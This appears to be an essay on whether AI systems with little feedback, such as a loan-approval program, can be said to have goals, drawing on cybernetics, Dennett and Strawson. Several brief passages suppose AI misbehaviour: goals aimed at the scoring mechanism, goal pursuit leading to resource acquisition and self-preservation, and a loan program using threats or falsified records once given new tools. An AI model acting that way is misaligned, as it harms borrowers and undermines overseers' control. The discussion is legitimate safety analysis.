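# Whether AI systems that get little feedback from the world can be said to have goals

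## The question and the terms it needs

Goal attribution means describing a system as having a particular goal, in order to explain or predict what it does. People routinely do this with one another, and with animals, companies and chess programs. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, care about goal attribution because correct attributions would help them predict what a system is likely to do in untested situations. Attributing goals is hard when a system affects the world through only a few outputs, or receives almost no information about their effects, because its behaviour then gives little evidence of any goal. The makers of such a system nearly always have a goal for it, which an observer can easily mistake for the system's own.

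A bank uses a loan program that reads an application and prints "yes" or "no". A clerk acts on the answer and the borrower repays or doesn't, but the program gets no information about either. A software company, by contrast, uses Claude Code, a coding program from the AI developer Anthropic. When a programmer tells it to fix failing tests, it can follow the steps listed in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*: run the tests, read the error messages, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again. If the tests still fail, that result feeds into the next step and the program can try something else.

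It seems natural to say that the coding program has the goal of passing tests, since it keeps changing what it does until they pass. It is harder to say whether the loan program has a goal. The bank bought it because it wants loans that borrowers repay, but a full description of the program, as a rule that matches applications to answers, need not mention repayment. The program's one-word answers don't rule out a goal, because a person who could only press a yes or no button could still care about repayment.

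### Three kinds of limit

The loan program is limited in more than one way. Its output channel, the route by which its outputs can change anything outside it, can carry only two messages. Those messages may have weak or unreliable effects if the clerk often overrules them. The program also receives no information about those effects.

A system can have any one of these limits without the others. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate small mazes. It had only four possible moves, but every move worked reliably and the model was shown the whole map at each step. A program that steers a sailing boat through a storm has hundreds of rudder settings and a constant position reading, but the waves undo much of what it does. A program that writes letters of medical advice can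 write almost anything and may change what its readers do, but it receives no replies.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a numerical example of unreliable effects. A mouse on the middle one of three squares can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If *p* is the chance that the mouse goes the way it chose and *q* the chance that the cheese is on the right, the two choices differ in their chance of getting the cheese by (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). This gap shrinks as the ice gets worse, and at *p* = 0.5 it is zero because both choices get the cheese half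 the time. The smaller the gap, the less the mouse loses by choosing wrongly, and the less an observer who allows for occasional mistakes can learn from its choices.

The information limit applies to feedback, not to all input. Feedback is information about the effects of a system's outputs that returns to the system and can change its later outputs. The loan program may take in twenty pages about each applicant, but none of it is about what earlier answers led to. The term comes from control engineering. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a textbook on the subject, calls a system closed loop when its parts influence one another in a cycle and open loop when something breaks the cycle. In a control textbook from Pearson, the distinction depends on whether the controller uses a measurement of the thing it controls. By that definition, a sensor doesn't close the loop if the controller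 ignores its reading. An AI system acts in a closed loop if feedback reaches it while it acts, and in an open loop if none does.

Missing information also makes it harder to judge a system from outside. Arghal and colleagues chose mazes with a full map partly because language models did badly when part of the maze was hidden, repeatedly retracing their steps. It is hard to tell from this behaviour whether a model is unable to find the exit or isn't trying to reach it.

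### When feedback arrives

Feedback can reach an AI system at different times, and distinguishing them requires a few terms from machine learning. Most current AI models learn from data and store what they learn in their weights, which are numbers that determine how strongly parts of the model affect one another. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the process of repeatedly adjusting these weights using examples. A frozen model is a trained model whose weights no longer change.

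A system's policy is the rule by which it turns inputs into outputs. It is written π(*a* | *s*), the probability that the system takes action *a* in situation *s*. The loan program's policy is the complete list of applications it approves.

Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that gives each output a score, called a reward. High scores make similar outputs more likely and low scores make them less likely. The scores may come from an automatic check, such as a test of whether a proof is correct, or from people who say which of several answers they prefer.

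Within-run feedback reaches a system during one task or conversation and doesn't change its weights. The coding program's test results are an example. So a frozen model can still get feedback and change course because of it. The boundary between runs is a little blurred in practice. According to Anthropic, each Claude Code session starts without the conversation history of earlier ones, but the program can save notes to a file, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever comes first, load at the start of the next session. What it finds out in one session can therefore affect its work in the next with no change to the weights.

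Training feedback changes a system's weights. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, describes this feedback as outside sources commenting on a system's output while its developers are still building it. A reward can depend on what an output did, such as whether a piece of code ran, and so provide information about its consequences. A label, the right answer attached to an example, also shapes the policy, but it provides no such information because it would be the same whatever the system had output.

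Feedback across generations, in which the effects of one model's outputs enter a later model's training data, is slower still. Sometimes this is deliberate. Bengio and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models on synthetic data (machine-produced text or images), for example when good data from other sources is scarce. It can also happen by accident, when a model's text ends up on websites that a later developer collects. Either way, the model that produced the data doesn't learn anything, since training changes the later model's weights.

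The loan program, for example, gets no feedback while it runs. Its developers probably trained it on old loans and how they turned out, but human clerks had approved those loans, so the outcomes weren't effects of the program's own answers. If the bank trains next year's version on the loans that this year's version approved, the consequences of this year's answers will affect next year's version. The claim that the program "never learns what followed" is therefore true of a single frozen version but may be false of the series of versions.

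### Four verdicts

Researchers use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, to state exactly what a system would be aiming at. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Reward is a 
score given to the system during training, while a utility function is an observer's statement of what the system pursues, and the two can differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that training favours internal goals that go with high reward, especially simple ones. A model might end up with a goal that only happened to accompany high reward, a goal about the scoring mechanism itself, or several conflicting goals.

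Given a candidate goal, there are four verdicts one can reach about a system.

It may have the goal and reach it, as the coding program seems to when the tests pass.

A system may have a goal and fail to achieve it. Adam Shimi's essay *Focus* (2020) imagines AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, losing again and again to the stronger AlphaZero. Shimi sees no reason to conclude that AlphaGo has stopped trying to win. Arghal and colleagues similarly warn that language models' consistent failures may reflect limited ability. But someone can play so badly that it becomes doubtful whether they are trying to win, and Shimi looked for a way to say where that point lies. He proposed collecting all the policies, including poor ones, that reinforcement learning produces when it rewards a given goal, and measuring how close a system's policy comes to that collection. He recognized that training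 can start from any policy and stop at once, so without a minimum amount of training, the collection would include every policy and every system would count as fully directed at every goal. Shimi suggested a minimum, gave it up in the discussion under the essay, and had no good replacement.

Alternatively, only the makers may have a goal for the system. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cases where goals are the agent's own desires from cases where they are its designer's. Much of the theory of AI doesn't need this distinction. In Legg and Hutter's *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, for example, the agent receives reward as part of what it perceives, and the environment defines the goal by defining when reward comes. That works for testing ability, but it doesn't help decide whether a program pursues anything, because a program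 that printed "yes" forever would be assigned the same goal as any other program in that environment. A commenter on Shimi's essay goes further and argues that the loop that keeps many trained systems on target runs through the researchers, so the real agent is the system together with the people running it.

Finally, there may be no goal at all. Kenton and colleagues mention a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as a valve would, though nobody intended it to.

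Three tests help to choose between these verdicts. The first is whether attributing the goal to the system helps to predict its behaviour, which is the idea behind the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". The second is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. The third is whether the results of the system's own outputs shaped it.

The loan program does poorly on the last two. If the clerks began to treat "yes" as a refusal, the frozen program would keep printing "yes" for the same applicants. The outcomes in its training data also resulted from other people's decisions. It does better on prediction, since someone who knew only that it "picks people who will repay" could guess many of its answers. The most plausible conclusion is that the bank has a goal and the program doesn't, but we couldn't have reached it from the prediction test alone.

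The prediction test is more useful when there is more behaviour to predict. Kenton and colleagues object to a version of it that counts a system as an agent if mentioning a goal shortens the description of its behaviour. Their reason is that when a system only ever makes one yes-or-no choice, the description is already about as short as it can be. The objection is weaker for the loan program, which gives one answer per application but handles many applications. Even twenty different applications allow 2²⁰ possible policies, a little over a million, so it would be informative to learn that the program's policy is one of the few that favour people who repay.

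Even then, several goals may fit the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask how one could tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it in under a certain number of minutes. The loan program raises the same problem. "Approve people who will repay", "approve people who resemble past borrowers who repaid" and "approve whomever the old clerks would have approved" might all lead to the same decision on every application so far. Goal-directedness is the degree to which pursuit of some goal explains a system's behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of it can be considered objective. Such a measure describes how well an observer's model fits the system.

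Attributing beliefs to a system leaves more room for disagreement about its goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) has the observer attribute to the system both a goal and an environment that it "believes" it is in, which need not be the real one. A program that seems to fail in the actual world may therefore be doing exactly what would achieve its goal in a different one. If a system gets plenty of feedback, an observer can check whether it corrects its mistakes, but without feedback almost any mistaken belief is compatible with its behaviour, and so more goals are too.

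### Why the verdict matters

Several goals may fit everything a system has done so far, but the choice among them matters because they can lead to different behavior when the system's circumstances change. The most important change here is an increase in what the system can do. Whether we attribute a particular goal to the system determines whether we expect it to use its new abilities to pursue that goal.

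Suppose the bank connects the loan program to software that can send messages and move money. If repayment were the program's own goal, it should use these new channels to get loans repaid, perhaps with polite reminders, perhaps with threats or falsified records. If the goal was only ever the bank's, the program will use the channels to send whatever its old rule happens to produce, which may be useless or harmful but won't be an effort to get loans repaid. The most worrying case is a system that has a goal but has so far lacked the means to reach it, because it has been harmless only due to a limit that someone is about to remove. Kenton and colleagues give a related reason to look for goal-directed systems: competent pursuit of a goal can turn harmful in conditions the designers didn't foresee, and many different goals give a system reason to acquire resources and keep itself running.

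Developers routinely remove such limits. Anthropic explains that without tools Claude can only respond with text, and that with them it can edit files, run commands, search the web and use outside services. The surrounding software supplies the tools, so a model can gain these output channels without any change to its weights. It keeps whatever goals it had, if any, when it could only produce text.

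## A thermostat, and a thermostat whose heater is disconnected

A room thermostat closes a switch when the temperature at its sensor is below the setting on its dial and opens the switch when the temperature is above it. Closing the switch turns on a heater, which warms the room and raises the temperature at the sensor. The thermostat's output channel is as narrow as the loan program's, since it can only turn something on or off, but it receives feedback constantly and so acts in a closed loop.

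If someone cuts the wire to the heater, the thermostat's sensor, dial and switch still work, but the room stays cold. Most people would say that the connected thermostat is trying to keep the room warm. It is less clear whether the disconnected one is trying and failing, or whether only the person in the room wants it to be warm.

### Purpose as negative feedback

The best-known case for saying that machines like this have a purpose of their own comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces one of the field's founding essays to Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor during the Second World War. The device had to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow,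 1943), classifies what things do by their inputs and outputs alone.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" counts any change of a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy for it, and passive otherwise, like that of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, defined as a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation in time or space to some other object or event. Purposeful behaviour can occur with or without feedback, and the paper calls it teleological when there is feedback. Feedback behaviour can also be predictive. An amoeba only follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be.

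Rosenblueth and his co-authors admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they didn't think that every machine has a purpose. A roulette wheel is designed to produce purposeless results. A clock has a use, but its movement doesn't tend towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. They contrasted these with a target-seeking torpedo, which they considered purposeful in itself. This is close to the distinction between a goal that a system has and a goal that only its makers or users have.

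The torpedo has negative feedback, which the gun lacks. In the essay's sense, negative feedback means that the gap between a thing's position and its goal controls what the thing does and holds back outputs that would overshoot. In the thermostat, the gap is the difference between the sensor reading and the dial setting.

Negative feedback doesn't guarantee success. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. A machine that chases a moving light can miss it in the same way, because each correction produces a larger error. Rosenblueth and colleagues still describe the patient as having a purpose, so on their view a system can have a goal, get feedback about it and still fail to reach it.

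Their general claim about feedback is harder to accept. They write that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", because some signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. Yet they then give examples of purposeful behaviour without feedback. A snake may strike at a frog, or a frog at a fly, so fast that nothing it sees during the strike could alter the movement. Someone may set a machine to run into a glowing object even though the machine can't detect light.

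The snake fits the general claim because it sees the frog before it strikes, so it gets a signal from its goal "at some time", though not while it is moving. But this uses a looser notion of feedback than the paper's own definition. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, restated that definition as the effects of a thing's behaviour acting back on it and opposing what it is doing. The frog's position before the strike isn't an effect of the strike. If feedback helped to aim this strike, it came from earlier strikes that hit or missed, or from natural selection among the snake's ancestors.

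The machine that can't detect light doesn't fit, because no signal from the light reaches it. The person who set it up saw the light and aimed the machine. That makes it much like the gun, which the essay excludes because reaching a goal isn't part of what a gun does by itself. So behaviour that corrects itself through negative feedback is an important kind of purposeful behaviour, but the essay doesn't show that all purpose depends on such feedback.

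### Searching for something that isn't there

A more damaging objection is that one can look for things that don't exist. Chemists have searched for elements that turned out not to be real, and a mouse can search a maze that holds no cheese. In such cases the goal doesn't exist and can't send signals, so signals from it can't be what makes the search purposeful. Tugby, in *Teleology*, traces the objection to the philosopher Richard Taylor in 1950 and notes that Israel Scheffler and others developed it from 1959 onwards. Taylor raised it during a bad-tempered exchange with Rosenblueth and Wiener, who complained in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior* that he objected to practically everything in the 1943 essay.

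This problem applies only partly to the thermostat. Its goal is a state of the room, not a separate object, so it doesn't need signals from a temperature the room hasn't reached. It needs only a reading of the present temperature and a setting to compare it with. The 1943 essay ends by defining the error as the difference between a thing's present state and the final state "interpreted as the purpose", which fits this case.

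But someone still has to do that interpreting, and if the room never reaches 20 degrees, it is unclear what makes 20 degrees the goal. As with the loan program, several goals may fit the same behaviour. Tugby suspects that his baby son has sometimes cried at night without waking anyone, and asks whether the crying was for milk, play or a cuddle. Nobody's response ended the crying, so the behaviour alone doesn't show which of these it was for.

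Tugby reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener resisted defining a machine's goal by what its designer wanted, because the two can differ. A complicated weapon might reliably hunt down targets that nobody meant it to attack, adjusting its course whenever they moved. Anyone who predicted its behavior from the designers' intentions would then be wrong.

Defenders of the cybernetic account have tried two other replies. One appeals to what the system would do in different circumstances. In Scheffler's example, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door, which never opens. If the door had opened in any of various ways, the dog would have gone out, and this is supposed to make getting out the dog's goal.

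But what the dog would do may not match what it is trying to do. Suppose the dog wants to leave the cave, but it is freezing outside. When the door opens, the dog feels the cold on its nose and decides to stay in. If we define its goal by what it would do when the door opened, then its goal all along was to stay in. We could add the condition "provided its goal doesn't change", but then the definition of a goal would mention goals. Requiring "ideal conditions" is circular too, though less obviously, because we can't tell which conditions are ideal for the dog without already knowing what it wants.

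The philosopher Fred Adams proposed instead that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal. In his view, the position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature, whether or not the room ever reaches it. This explains how a system can have a goal that is never realised, since pictures and descriptions can be of things that don't exist. Critics reply that a dial represents a temperature only to people who read it, and that calling it the thermostat's own representation is a metaphor taken from how we describe minds.

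Tugby concludes that what a system would do is evidence of its goal but isn't the goal itself. That evidence can help someone predict the system. If a researcher opens the cave door on twenty mild days and the dog leaves every time, its staying inside on one freezing day hardly counts against the idea that it wants to get out. The circularity is a serious problem for a philosopher who hopes to define goals without mentioning them, but an observer can still test whether a system has a particular goal.

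### What the thermostat's goal is about

In the reply, Adams assumes that the dial stands for a temperature. Dennett (1981) uses a thermostat in *True Believers* to give a reason to doubt even that.

Dennett starts from the intentional stance, on which the prediction test is based. An observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicts that it will act on them. Dennett contrasts this with predicting from physics and with predicting from a thing's design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. He holds that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs and desires.

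He then raises an objection to his own view, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. Treating it as a rational agent with that belief and desire correctly predicts that it will stay put. If correct prediction were enough, the lectern and everything else would have goals.

Dennett answers that the stance doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do, because everybody already knew it wouldn't move and he had made up the belief and the desire to fit. With people, the stance gives predictions that no other practical method could. When a man phones home to say he is bringing his boss to dinner, and his wife asks him to pick up some wine, a listener can predict that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The listener doesn't need to know the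 route, the traffic or which shop sells the wine.

The thermostat falls between the lectern and the husband. Dennett calls talk of its beliefs a handy crutch for people who aren't mechanically minded, since an engineer can understand the device completely without it. He goes along with it anyway to see what the beliefs could be about. One might allow the thermostat half a dozen beliefs, covering whether the room's temperature is too low or too high, whether the boiler is running, and how to use the boiler to warm the room.

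Crediting the thermostat with beliefs about heat or a boiler is too generous, because it has no concept of either. So Dennett replaces the content of its beliefs with letters. The device can believe that *A* is too *F* or too *G*, and that if it wants *A* to be more *F* it should do *K*. Nothing inside it determines what the letters stand for. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train. If its state is about a particular boiler, that is only because someone connected it to that boiler.

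Dennett then gives the device an eye that can recognize people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is. He gives it enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It can now choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device more complicated inside and less suitable for running anything except the heating of a room. Once no one can think of another place where it would work, Dennett says, it has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

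He finds no point at which real beliefs suddenly appear. As the device gains more connections with the world, fewer interpretations of it fit them all. The same holds for its goal, since a desire for *A* to be more *F* is a desire for warmth only if *F* means warm. Having few connections with the world therefore leaves open what a system's goal is about, even if the system gets constant feedback. The plain thermostat gets as much feedback as it could use, yet its mechanism would serve a water tank equally well.

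### Cutting the wire

Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 degrees, the room is at 15, and someone has cut the wire to the heater. The switch closes and stays closed.

Once the heater is disconnected, we can correctly predict that the switch will be closed either by saying that the thermostat wants the room at 20 and believes it's colder, or by saying that the switch closes below 20. Talk of wanting adds no more here than it did for the lectern. It was useful while the heater was connected, because a visitor who knew only that the thermostat was keeping the room at 20 could predict the temperature at midnight without knowing anything about the weather, the insulation or the heater, just as Dennett's listener could predict the car's arrival without knowing the route. With the wire cut, the midnight temperature depends on the weather and the walls, and knowing the setting doesn't help the visitor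 predict it.

Connected or not, the thermostat does badly on the test of whether it would act differently if its actions had different effects. If someone wired its switch to an air conditioner, the switch would close at 15 degrees, the room would get colder, and the switch would stay closed for as long as the power lasted. The device doesn't work out what closing the switch will do. Its designers did that, and they would build it differently if heaters cooled rooms, but they are not part of the device.

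The blue-minimizing robot, a well-known thought experiment, raises the same doubt about a machine with much more power over its surroundings. The robot rolls forward, scans the scene with a camera and fires a laser at any area where the blue component of the image passes a threshold. An onlooker would probably say its goal is to destroy blue objects. But when a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot shoots the hologram on every visit and ignores the projector. If someone fits a colour-inverting lens over its camera, it doesn't resist, and it then shoots yellow things. The robot's inventor concluded that it carries out a behaviour and isn't minimizing anything. If there was a goal of destroying blue things, it belonged to whoever ordered the robot. A reader added that "blue" isn't the right word, because white and teal things would also set off the laser.

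Another reader defended the robot's goal with control theory. A controller has a variable to control, a reference value for it, and an action that reduces the difference between them. Here the variable is the number of blue objects, the reference value is zero, and the action is firing the laser. Among blue objects that lasers can't damage, the robot would fail to reduce the number, but it would still be a controller, just one too weak for the task. When the inventor objected that the program contains no such variable, the reader replied that a thermostat removed from its surroundings also just responds to a stimulus, closing a switch when its sensor is cold. In a room with a heater, the same response keeps the temperature steady.

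An observer can find out what a system controls by disturbing one thing after another and seeing which disturbances the system cancels out. In the critic's next example, someone holds a candle near the thermostat's sensor, and the heater stays off while the rest of the room gets colder. So the thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor, and it controls the room's temperature only as long as the two rise and fall together.

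The defence works well for a thermostat whose heater is too weak for a January night. The heater runs constantly and the room settles at 12 degrees instead of dropping to 2, so there is a visible push in one direction. If the heater's wire is cut, there is no push. The device won't counteract any candles, open windows or ice the observer introduces, so this kind of experiment can no longer identify a controlled variable. Calling the device a controller because the room would warm up if someone reconnected the heater requires a reason to prefer that connection to others, since a tank would also fill to a certain level if someone connected the device to a float and a valve. That reason has to come from how people normally install the device, and so from what they want from it.

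Ernest Nagel's version of the cybernetic account supports the same conclusion. As Tugby explains it, a goal-directed system can reach its goal from different starting points and by different routes, and it compensates for disturbances along the way. Both abilities come in degrees. A ball in a bowl seems to have them too, since it rolls back to the bottom whenever someone pushes it. Nagel didn't want to credit the ball with a goal, so he added the condition that the parts that compensate for one another must be able to vary independently. His example was the governor that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the governor's arms. The ball fails this condition because it can't be disconnected from the forces that return it to the bottom of the bowl.

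On this account, a thermostat qualifies as having a goal partly because it can be disconnected from its heater. But the goal belongs to the whole system, meaning the thermostat together with the heater and the room, or the governor together with the engine. Cutting the wire leaves a part of that system that still follows its rule, not a smaller system that has the same goal but can't reach it.

A thermostat connected to its heater seems to be part of a system with a very modest goal, keeping the temperature at a sensor near a setting. Once the heater is disconnected, we seem to have no reason to attribute a goal to the thermostat beyond the one its owner has.

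This verdict does not extend to everything that loses its effect on the world. Suppose someone cut all the outputs of Dennett's enriched device, so that it could no longer run the boiler or order fuel. It would still recognize shivering people, conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December and work out which dealer to buy from. An observer who could follow this activity inside the device could make sense of it as an effort to heat a room and as very little else. Much of the evidence for the device's goal is therefore internal and would remain after the outputs were cut, whereas the plain thermostat's goal depended almost entirely on what people had attached it to.

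### How much control a sensor can give

The thermostat with a weak heater still had some control over the room, and the one with a cut wire had none. We can use information theory to measure control and calculate how much of it feedback can provide.

Uncertainty is measurable in bits. A coin that is equally likely to be lying heads or tails up carries 1 bit of uncertainty, and a coin that is certainly heads up carries none. One can then measure control by how far it reduces uncertainty about the state of the thing under control. In 2000 the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a limit on this reduction:

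ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I

Here ΔH(closed) is the reduction that a controller with a sensor achieves, ΔH(open) is the largest reduction possible without a sensor, and I is the number of bits of information about the state that the controller gets from its sensor. Feedback can therefore increase the reduction by at most the number of bits the sensor supplies.

A coin in a box is equally likely to be heads or tails up. A controller can turn it over or leave it alone, but without a sensor it can't reduce the uncertainty about which side is up. If it always turns the coin over, heads becomes tails and tails becomes heads, so the chances are still even. They also stay even if it leaves the coin alone or chooses at random.

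With a perfect sensor, the controller can check the coin and turn it over only if it shows tails. The coin then always ends up heads, so the controller has removed the whole 1 bit of uncertainty.

If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time and the controller follows the same rule, the coin ends up heads with probability 0.9 and tails with probability 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the controller has removed about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit when the sensor is perfect. The sensor supplies exactly this much information, so no other rule could do better.

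Feedback matters so much here because the result of turning a coin over depends on how the coin was lying. If the controller could instead press a button that sets the coin to heads whichever way it lay, it would remove the full bit of uncertainty without a sensor. Similarly, a spring can pull a door shut without detecting how far open it is. A system can reach the same result every time without feedback if its outputs are strong enough to override the starting state.

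Touchette and Lloyd also count any reading of the state as sensor information, including a single look before acting. The snake's view of the frog would qualify, although it isn't information about the effects of the snake's own actions. The theorem limits the value of knowing the state, however the controller came to know it.

Disconnecting the heater corresponds to gluing the coin to the bottom of the box. A perfect sensor still supplies 1 bit, but turning the coin and leaving it now have the same effect, so the controller removes no uncertainty. The theorem still holds, because it sets only an upper limit. We also can't infer a controller's goal from how much uncertainty it removes. A controller that always leaves the coin heads up and one that always leaves it tails up each remove 1 bit, although they would have opposite goals. If the coin is glued down, both remove 0 bits, as does a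 controller with no goal.

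## Beings that want things and cannot act

A controller might still be aiming to turn a coin to heads even if the coin is glued down. The philosopher Galen Strawson invented a race of creatures to show that a being could want something without being able to do anything about it, or even being inclined to. If he is right, the lack of an output channel doesn't prove that a system has no goal.

### The weather watchers

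In *Mental Reality* (1994), Strawson imagines creatures who live scattered over the surface of a planet, rooted to the ground, and take a deep interest in the local weather. They are intelligent, have sensations and emotions, and understand that there is a world around them. But they lack the physiology for any kind of behaviour, and nothing they think or feel has an effect that anyone else could observe. They aren't even disposed to behave in any way. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), explain that the creatures can't perform mental actions either. Images and thoughts come to them, but they can't call one up deliberately. They also know that they can't change the weather, but Strawson claims that they can still want it to be one way or another.

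His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There could be creatures like this.
2. Some of them want the weather to be a certain way.
3. None of them is disposed to act.
4. So wanting something can't consist in being disposed to act.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Much of the support for the claim that the creatures want anything comes from human examples. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees with Strawson that people want many things they believe they can't influence, such as the result of a match they are watching. A mother may even want her child to apologise without prompting from her. Still, a football fan can cheer, and might do much more if she thought it would help. These examples show that people can want things without acting to get them, but Strawson needs his stranger creatures to show that a being can want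 things without even a disposition to act.

### Desire as a disposition to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. A disposition may never show itself, as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Someone who craves a mango but can't face a trip to the shop still has the disposition, so on this theory she still has the desire.

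This simple version counts some tics as desires, since a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. The philosopher Michael Smith defends a more careful version, in which desiring something means being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Even this version may count too much as desire. Dennis Stampe imagines a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault, and who gets so nervous that she serves in exactly that way, though she doesn't want to double-fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this problem by defining a desire as a state whose function is to produce actions, whether or not it produces any on a given occasion. The player's belief isn't a desire under this definition, because its function isn't to cause the fault.

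The functional version distinguishes a paralysed person from a weather watcher. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, and a paralysed person's desire for water could likewise keep the function of getting her to drink. Weather watchers are a species that has never moved, so it's hard to see how any of their states could have acquired the function of producing movement.

Defenders of the action-based theory can reply that the weather watchers do have dispositions to act, but their bodies prevent these from ever showing. Döring and Eker imagine a weather watcher called Wendy who strongly favours snow and dislikes rain. Suppose, impossibly, that Wendy could call up images at will and thought that picturing a type of weather would help to cause it. She would then picture snow but not rain. Something about Wendy as she is now must account for this difference, and Döring and Eker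 say it is a disposition she can never exercise.

Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, defends Strawson by limiting what can trigger a disposition. Without limits, he says, he would already be disposed to create universes, since he might do so if someone turned him into a god who could. Strawson's own limit is that the trigger can't include turning the thing into an agent. Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of Wagner's *Tristan und Isolde*, but a heap of the chemicals that make him up isn't, even though it would applaud if someone arranged it into a copy of him. A paralysed person is already an agent and keeps her dispositions, which is partly why paralysis is so frustrating. Milligan also excludes changes in beliefs about which acts would work, because he thinks such a change gives someone a new disposition rather than triggering an old one. He cites Smith's *Galen Strawson and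 the Weather Watchers* (1998) for the objection that the difference between having a disposition and being disposed to acquire one is a quibble.

If Wendy gained control of the weather, she would make it snow, whether she had that disposition all along or acquired it with the control. The distinction may well be a quibble for someone who wants to predict what a system will do once it has an output channel. But the example doesn't help anyone discover what Wendy wants, because Döring and Eker stipulated her preference for snow and worked out from it what she would do. An observer could open the cave door to see what Scheffler's dog wants, but couldn't run a similar experiment on Wendy.

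Döring and Eker credit Wendy with dispositions but deny that she desires snow. They hold that nobody can desire something while being sure that nothing they could do would help bring it about, and that such a person only wishes for it. If they are right, Strawson's case is incoherent as he describes it, because he gives the creatures both desires and a belief that rules desires out. Döring and Eker also doubt that such creatures could think of themselves as acting at all. Milligan points to bereaved people, who want someone back while seeing that nothing can be done, and calls such desires deep. This dispute matters less for goal attribution than it might seem, because Döring and Eker agree that wishes involve an inclination to act. Their account allows Wendy's wish to become a desire if she comes to believe that she can make it snow, so a system's wishes also matter when someone is about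 to connect it to the outside world.

A more radical reply is that there is no fact about which desires the creatures have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes interpretationist theories, which are close to Dennett's view of attribution. According to these theories, an organism has desires because it behaves in enough of the right ways for others to interpret it as having them. Weather watchers don't behave at all, so their behavior can't distinguish one who wants snow from one who wants rain. An interpretationist could conclude that neither has any definite desire.

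The interpretationist's reply assumes that desires depend on behaviour, which Strawson denies. A functionalist, who identifies a desire by its typical causes and effects inside the mind, can find many differences between the two creatures. One creature keeps thinking about snow, notices any cloud that might bring some, and is delighted by the first flakes. The reply is much stronger when applied to something with very little going on inside it, such as a thermostat with a cut wire.

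### Desire as pleasure, and desire as learning

Strawson himself thinks desire is tied to feeling. On the simplest pleasure-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strawson has two reasons for his view. He thinks that a mental state can't be about anything without consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire. He also thinks we can conceive of beings that have feelings but no dispositions to act, possibly including people with certain brain injuries, and that they would seem to want whatever would please them. If he is right, whether a being can want things depends on whether it can feel, not on whether it can act.

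Roughley accepts the case against action-based theories but thinks it works equally well against Strawson's. People often want things that they expect no pleasure from. Someone may take cold showers purely for his health, and a cleaner who wants to empty an office bin probably doesn't expect to enjoy it. A disposition to feel pleasure isn't enough for desire either. We might enjoy experiences possible only on Alpha Centauri, but we can't want them because we have no concept of them.

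Roughley also takes away the weather watchers' feelings. His "Disaffected Weather Watchers" still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them, but feel nothing either way. He thinks they can still want things, because he takes wanting to be an attitude one could express by saying "Let it be the case that it snows". Belief is the one capacity he won't remove, since a creature can't require things to be a certain way without some idea of how things are.

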